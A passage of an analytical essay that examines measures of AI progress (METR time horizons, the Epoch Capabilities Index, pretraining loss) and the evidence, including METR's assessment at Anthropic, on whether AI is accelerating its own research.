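The bottom row is much less certain than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, the doubling time over those six months could be anywhere from about 1.4 months, a large speed-up, to 8 months, which is slower than the original trend. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, also warns that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

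The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Suppose the estimate rested on ten tasks of 16 hours each, with β = 0.6. Solving six of them instead of four would raise a model's estimated horizon from 10 hours to 26.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes many hours. Having four people attempt each of 20 new forty-hour tasks would take up to 3,200 hours, more than all the timing in the first study. By November METR had its own index, called MCI, which it used in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

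### Success half the time

Critics also object to the 50% standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a chart of 50% success does not address. He adds that METR's existing tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if models must succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

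On the logistic curve, the model with a four-hour 50% horizon and β = 0.6 would have a 95% horizon of 8 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over one minute. Few employers would rely on a model for a four-hour job without checking the result if it succeeded only half the time.

METR replies that it cannot measure 99% horizons well. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect model will score only 99%. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

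If METR is right about that, requiring higher reliability makes the forecast dates later without changing the shape of the curve. In the worked example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or 16 months at the old doubling time and 8 months at the newer one. The 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings behind, or between two and four and a half years. These delays assume that the curve keeps its shape near 100%, where METR has the least evidence.

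A 50% success rate also usually combines tasks the model reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the reliable third would get much better results than the 50% figure suggests, but it is difficult to know this in advance.

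### One score from many benchmarks

The ECI compares models by their benchmark scores, without timing people. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. In the usual form of the method, a model with ability θ gets an expected score of σ(a(θ − b)) on a benchmark with difficulty b, where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

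A benchmark that has become too easy can be replaced by a harder one, as long as some models take both. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 80%, so the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for B. On a harder benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 80%. If the odds of a correct answer rise equally fast with capability on both benchmarks, C is as far above B as B is above A. C's odds on the old benchmark, which it never took, should then be 16 to 1, a score of 94%.

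Epoch AI sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Like a temperature in Celsius, an ECI score has no natural zero, so a model with 150 points is not 15% more capable than one with 130. Equal gains in points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A straight line on an ECI chart can therefore be read like a straight line on a logarithmic chart of time horizons, and acceleration appears on both as an upward bend.

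The frontier score on Epoch AI's ECI rose 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 18 points a year. It then rose 8.6 points in the seven months to March 2026, or about 15 points a year, reaching 158.55 with GPT-5.4 Pro. The apparent slowdown is well within the margin of error, since the interval for GPT-5.4 Pro starts at 156.1. Marcus noted that even Mythos, which had gone off the top of METR's chart, was not far from the ECI trend.

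### Tests for acceleration

METR defended its exponential trend by showing that, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted the time horizons much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbola. Since then, enough reasoning models have appeared to allow a more demanding test. These models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports such a test from April. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This method favours curves that forecast well over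 curves that only fit past data.

Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine how fast the growth was or whether it was still speeding up. Forecasts from these curves therefore differ widely. The pair of lines implies that the pace changes once and time horizons then return to exponential growth, while a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

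WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

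The test had little chance of finding a ceiling because none of the eight curves flattens towards one, and Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves to bend only upwards. The fits with two straight lines could have shown slower growth after the break, but they showed faster growth.

The frontier trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread that began in 2024, separates ECI scores by developer. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's scores rose in an approximately straight line before and after its pace changed.

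If both breaks have the same cause, each company got one boost from large-scale training in reasoning, with Anthropic getting it later, and the frontier did not speed up twice. Many people have instead credited AI coding assistants for Anthropic's break. Nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. The data for single companies are sparse, so the timing does not settle what caused the breaks, but it is a good reason not to assume from these two that more will follow.

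### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper.

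METR's later measurements can be used to check this curve. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by the user tdko gives METR's figure for o3, released in April 2025, as 92 minutes. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original task set. An S-curve of this type is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. If the fitted curve was between those two values at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

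Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to the chart in December 2025, had already exceeded that. Its horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which now has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The enlarged task set complicates the comparison, because GPT-5 scores about 3 hours on it. But even a ceiling of 6 hours is only half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos reached about 16 hours.

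The S-curve had fitted the earlier data with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. It scored so well because Ge and colleagues squared the gap between the curve and the horizon itself, while METR works with logarithms. Missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by half adds 2² = 4 to the squared error, while missing a 160-minute horizon by half adds 80² = 6,400. The curve could therefore achieve a low error by fitting a handful of models from 2025 closely, even if it fitted those from the previous six years poorly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors is not fair.

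Their more interesting proposal treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They date the peak of base-model progress to November 2024, and they projected that reasoning, which multiplies what the base model can do, would reach its inflection point in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off.

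They also prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component flattens, and stops growing after the last one does. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, but Ge and colleagues stress that exponential growth ends if the breakthroughs stop.

METR's chart cannot test this second forecast, because its last reliable measurements date from before July. Other evidence shows no sign of a plateau, though one could still come later. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and MCI were still on their earlier trends in early December, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than before. Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a firm prediction.

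METR responds to S-curve arguments in general by saying that it has seen no slowdown, and that an S-curve fitted only to early data can put the ceiling almost anywhere. For the same reason, the good exponential fit so far is weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

### Whether longer tasks are harder in equal steps

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaces the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve whose shape is estimated from the data.

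The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, are affected most, and for some of them the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch cannot explain the rapid growth since 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They point out that release dates are not used to estimate horizons, so the growth comes from the data, not the method.

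They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of task a model can complete. If so, it is more useful for checking whether models are improving steadily than for predicting when they will be able to do a month's work.

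A forecast of when models will complete month-long tasks depends on how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. If difficulty levels off again, a modest gain in ability could extend horizons from days to months. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall even while models keep improving at the same pace. A straight line fitted to today's tasks would not predict either change.

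METR has also examined its own assumptions, in a March 2026 study by Alexander Barry of how modelling choices affect the estimates. The study appears in *Notes*, METR's list of less formal research. According to Nguyen and Fithian, one of Barry's variants gives every model the same slope, β, and predicts unseen results better than METR's original version, which estimates β separately for each model. A shared slope helps most when a model fails only a few tasks, because its own results then provide little evidence of how fast its success rate falls, and results from other models can fill the gap. In the same month, METR corrected a mistake in the part of its calculation that restrains extreme fits.

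### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

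OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki and published in November 2026, reported the loss of the company's models on code from its own software that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

These differences in loss compound over a passage. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the probability that the model gives to the right answer for a typical token rises from 37% to 47%. Over 100 tokens, the losses add up to 99 and 76, so the better model gives the whole passage a probability e^23 times as high, or about ten billion times.

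*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities in that range but cannot yet name them.

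The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the preceding years were. Most of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The slope since February is at most about twice as steep as the slope from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Averaged over the time since GPT-4, the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is only about 0.04 a year.

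The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, sees the acceleration as OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If delayed gains caused the acceleration, the slope will ease in 2027 as they run out, whereas a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development would keep it steep or make it steeper.

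The measurement could also account for part of the shape. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress in the middle years and make the later acceleration look sharper. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

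A more basic limit is that the loss measures only pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 it barely moved, yet the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a ninetyfold increase. The gains came from reasoning and other training done after pretraining. Conversely, a company could make a large advance in pretraining that users notice only months later, once it has trained a finished product from the new model.

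Nobody knows how low the loss can go, but the floor is above zero because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, and each small reduction in loss to bring a larger increase in intelligence. A flattening loss curve would therefore not show that capability was levelling off.

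Other companies have begun to publish their own figures. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using the same test and the same tokens as OpenAI, so the two companies' models can be compared directly. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan values the measure for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has reservations about using it to set limits on development.

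The sharp break in OpenAI's loss has not produced a similar break in the ECI or MCI, and it is unclear why. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If a model predicts text better than its predecessor but gains less from reasoning at length, its loss would improve more than its benchmark scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its main research.

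## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic and OpenAI now leave much of their programming to AI, and both improved their models quickly in 2026. AI may not be the reason, since both companies also bought more chips, hired more researchers and finished long-running projects. If AI is the reason, it may have sped up research only once, after which progress continues at a faster but steady pace. Runaway progress would require each improvement to speed up the next.

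### A model of the feedback loop

The formula that Chan and colleagues use is a special case of a standard equation for the growth of software efficiency, A. When A doubles, the same result takes half as much computation. With research effort written as E, the equation is

(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, and the other symbols are defined as before. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A and the right-hand side becomes c × A^(λ − β). Growth then accelerates if r, the ratio λ ÷ β, is above 1. With β set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times if r is 1.2 and 1.23 times if r is 0.7. The table covers ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, and assumes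 the first takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years |

Even if r is below 1, progress can speed up dramatically for a while. Suppose r is 0.7 and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The growth rate jumps fivefold (10^0.7) and then starts to fall, but it doesn't return to its original level until A has improved about 215-fold. During the first year, this would be hard to distinguish from runaway growth.

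For the same reason, a measured doubling of the pace is by itself weak evidence about r. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about a new paper that models both how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### Scarce chips and stubborn tasks

Research also needs computing power for experiments. In the most restrictive version of the model, experiments are the only input, so extra AI researchers add nothing. If computing power for experiments doubles every six months and r is 1.2, A settles into doubling every five months, with no feedback from AI. If the supply of chips then stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

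Cotra's calculation gives labour and experiments equal weight, which places it between the two versions. If the stock of chips is fixed, effort grows only with the square root of A. Each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the one before, even if r is 1.2, and growth accelerates only if r is above 2. Better software could restore part of the feedback loop by reducing the compute each experiment needs, provided that small experiments are a good enough guide to large training runs.

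Tasks that AI cannot do have a similar effect. If AI does four fifths of the work ten times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done 3.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). Doubling the speed of the AI raises this only to 4.2, and no speed can raise it above 5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The limit rises when AI takes over more of the work. If people kept only a tenth of the work, AI at its original speed would get the job done 5.3 times as fast, so widening the range of tasks AI can do can matter more than making it faster.

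Both companies describe such limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic has found that people cannot review code as fast as its models write it.

### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

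Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. People also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of labour.

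Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because the other half of the work would fill the day. An eightfold rise therefore means researchers are using much more code for each piece of research. Kwa concludes that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

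Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's post reported that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. If AI research works that way, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from testing its models on research tasks. For each new model, the company measures how much faster Claude can make a small training program run. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The results show a large gain in a narrow skill, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in real training.

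In another test, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

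Claude is weakest at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen poorly, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude judged that the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

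Anthropic argues that Claude's difficulty in choosing good problems matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work. By Amdahl's law, that can make research several times faster, but it cannot produce runaway acceleration unless the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

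### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders had no way to check such figures until Anthropic gave METR access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the information it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents on what AI had contributed by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

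The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and did not otherwise change, but that the unreleased models make this argument hard to defend.

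METR's staff find a wider range of values plausible than its confidence interval covers. Most of those on the project came to think Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

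The estimated speedup also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from a starting point that was set too low.

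### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls the figure uncertain. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had also sped up, and METR found that it had not. METR thinks causes other than compute and AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

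The case that AI accounts for part of the speedup rests partly on informal staff polls. Staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR finds such answers hard to interpret, and people often misjudge gains of this kind. But the estimates are consistent with a doubled pace of progress because, as Cotra argued, progress rises far less than labour does.

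AI still works mostly as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* nevertheless calls the findings some of the clearest evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

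METR also looked for limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that might stop progress within 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This finding matters most for a runaway, since in the model a shortage of experiments can break the loop even when AI labour is plentiful. It is also among the least secure, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its current view.

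In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at Mythos, which makes the slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, progress still accelerated, but part of the steeper slope METR measured came from the arrival of a larger type of model. dprkay suggests that such a jump could fit METR's finding on compute if Mythos Preview was on the compute trend of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. dprkay also points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a major factor, and that a third prefers a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

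In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although they leave open how much AI contributed. METR's point about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because companies also spend on experiments, data and staff.

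### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, that material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

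ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

The defence is reasonable, but it leaves the public with the weakest part of the evidence. Anyone can argue about the AECI slope, but the inference that it steepened "mostly because of AI" rests on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR says that even this material had several plausible interpretations.

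Two details of the process affect how far its findings can be trusted. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. During talks with Anthropic, one member of METR's team also received a job offer from the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both details. It also had little reason to exaggerate, because the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

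### The smaller change at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* followed two weeks later, in November 2026, updating its September report. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated.

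Yet the pace of improvement barely increased. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured for the frontier as a whole since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

| Comparison | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 (METR) | 1.9 |
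| The same, with a one-off jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same period, with models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's models since August 2025, against Epoch AI's frontier trend | 1.17 |
| Reasoning models against earlier types (Epoch AI) | 2.3 |

The bottom row shows the pace rising from 6 points a year to 14. That increase is larger than the change at Anthropic, and it happened when AI was too weak to do much research. A new training method can evidently double the pace without any feedback loop, so a doubling alone cannot show that a loop exists.

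The OpenAI figure also has problems. It compares one company's index with another organisation's trend for all companies. The earlier period also already includes OpenAI's gain from reasoning models, while Anthropic's baseline starts before its comparable gain. Some of the gap between 1.17 and 1.9 therefore comes from where each comparison begins.

Timing may explain more of it. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents did less work in total than its human researchers, and a model can take months to train and release. If heavy use of agents speeds up progress, most of the effect should appear in models released in 2027. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February, which could be an early sign, though the company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment.

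OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their team's computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below the factor of 12 at Anthropic. If Cotra is right that it takes about ten times the labour to double the pace, a factor of 1.7 would hardly show up in an index.

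Agents' help at OpenAI is also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but only 25% of requests for code to run and serve models. The researchers who refined and tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with all the main ideas. But some researchers who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones.

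Evidence from outside the companies is also mixed. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records, with January 2026 as the likely breakpoint. It found that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and that mathematical results had sped up somewhat. Optimizations, such as faster algorithms, are the closest of the three to AI research. They showed no dramatic change, but companies may keep their best ones secret.

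### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The model offers a check on Naam's estimate that the feedback must be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If r is 1.2, the pace stays constant only if research effort rises by 78%, or 0.83 of a doubling, each time A doubles. In the Amdahl example, where people keep a fifth of the work, doubling the speed of AI raised output by 17%, or 0.22 of a doubling. The feedback would have to be nearly four times stronger to keep the pace constant, which makes Naam's range plausible.

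Reports from Anthropic's staff allow a second check. Their median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by 4 in March 2026, and by October the figure was about 12, so effective labour tripled in seven months. If software efficiency tripled each year in the past, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and grew twice as fast in 2026, it would have doubled about 1.85 times in those seven months, while labour doubled 1.58 times. If labour is half of research effort, each doubling of software efficiency produced 0.43 of a doubling in effort. The feedback loop would have to be about twice as strong to sustain itself.

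That estimate is generous. If the true gain in labour was half as many doublings as the staff reported, the shortfall is fourfold. If, in addition, half of the improvement in AI came from extra computing power, which no software loop can supply, the shortfall is nearly eightfold. Naam's range is therefore plausible under sceptical assumptions but too pessimistic if the staff's own figures are right.

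These numbers can change, because they describe research in which people still do essential work, and the loop gets stronger as AI takes over that work. With all the labour automated and r at 1.2, the loop would sustain itself if labour were the only input that mattered, but it would still fall short by a factor of 1.7 if experiments counted for half. A runaway therefore depends less on how useful AI is today than on how completely it can replace researchers and how far it can reduce the need for experiments.

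### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of its progress, and the company changed its public position on whether this had happened within three months. Its August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

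METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement commits the company to treating the acceleration as real, but it doesn't add a measurement to METR's.

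### Data that would settle the dispute

Most of the missing data already exist inside the companies. The most useful would be algorithmic efficiency over time, or how much computation each successive model needed to reach the same pretraining loss or benchmark score. This separates the effect of better software from that of more hardware, which neither the ECI nor AECI does. METR saw such estimates at Anthropic but could not publish them. Companies that fear giving away their methods could release the efficiency figures without saying what produced them.

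To estimate AI's share, researchers would also need monthly data on headcount and computing power for experiments. If efficiency sped up while both grew at their old rates, hiring and spending could not explain the change. A common index that includes unreleased models and dates each by the end of its training would remove much of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's baselines.

A controlled trial would give stronger evidence about cause than OpenAI's survey, which asked a hypothetical question. A company could withdraw its best agents from randomly chosen research teams for three months, the period used in the survey, and compare how many improvements each team got into the next model. That would set back a company racing its competitors, and three months may be too short to capture the larger ideas.

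Determining whether the loop sustains itself will take longer. If AI has given research a large one-time boost, the growth rate of efficiency should level off or decline even as companies keep using more agents. If r is high enough, that growth rate should keep rising even when the growth of computing power slows. A single change in slope cannot distinguish between these two cases, so the test requires data from several generations of models.

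OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Naam has called on Anthropic to be as open as OpenAI, and describes Anthropic's redactions as irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

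## Whether benchmark gains appear in real work

A benchmark task usually comes with a clear goal, the information needed to reach it, and a program that marks the answer. People at work often have to find out what their colleagues want, track down the information, and judge whether the result is good enough. AI can therefore improve much faster on benchmarks than in a job.

### Why scores can rise faster than usefulness

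Much depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes and checking an AI's attempt takes c minutes. If the AI succeeds with probability p and the person redoes every failure, the job takes on average

c + (1 − p) × T

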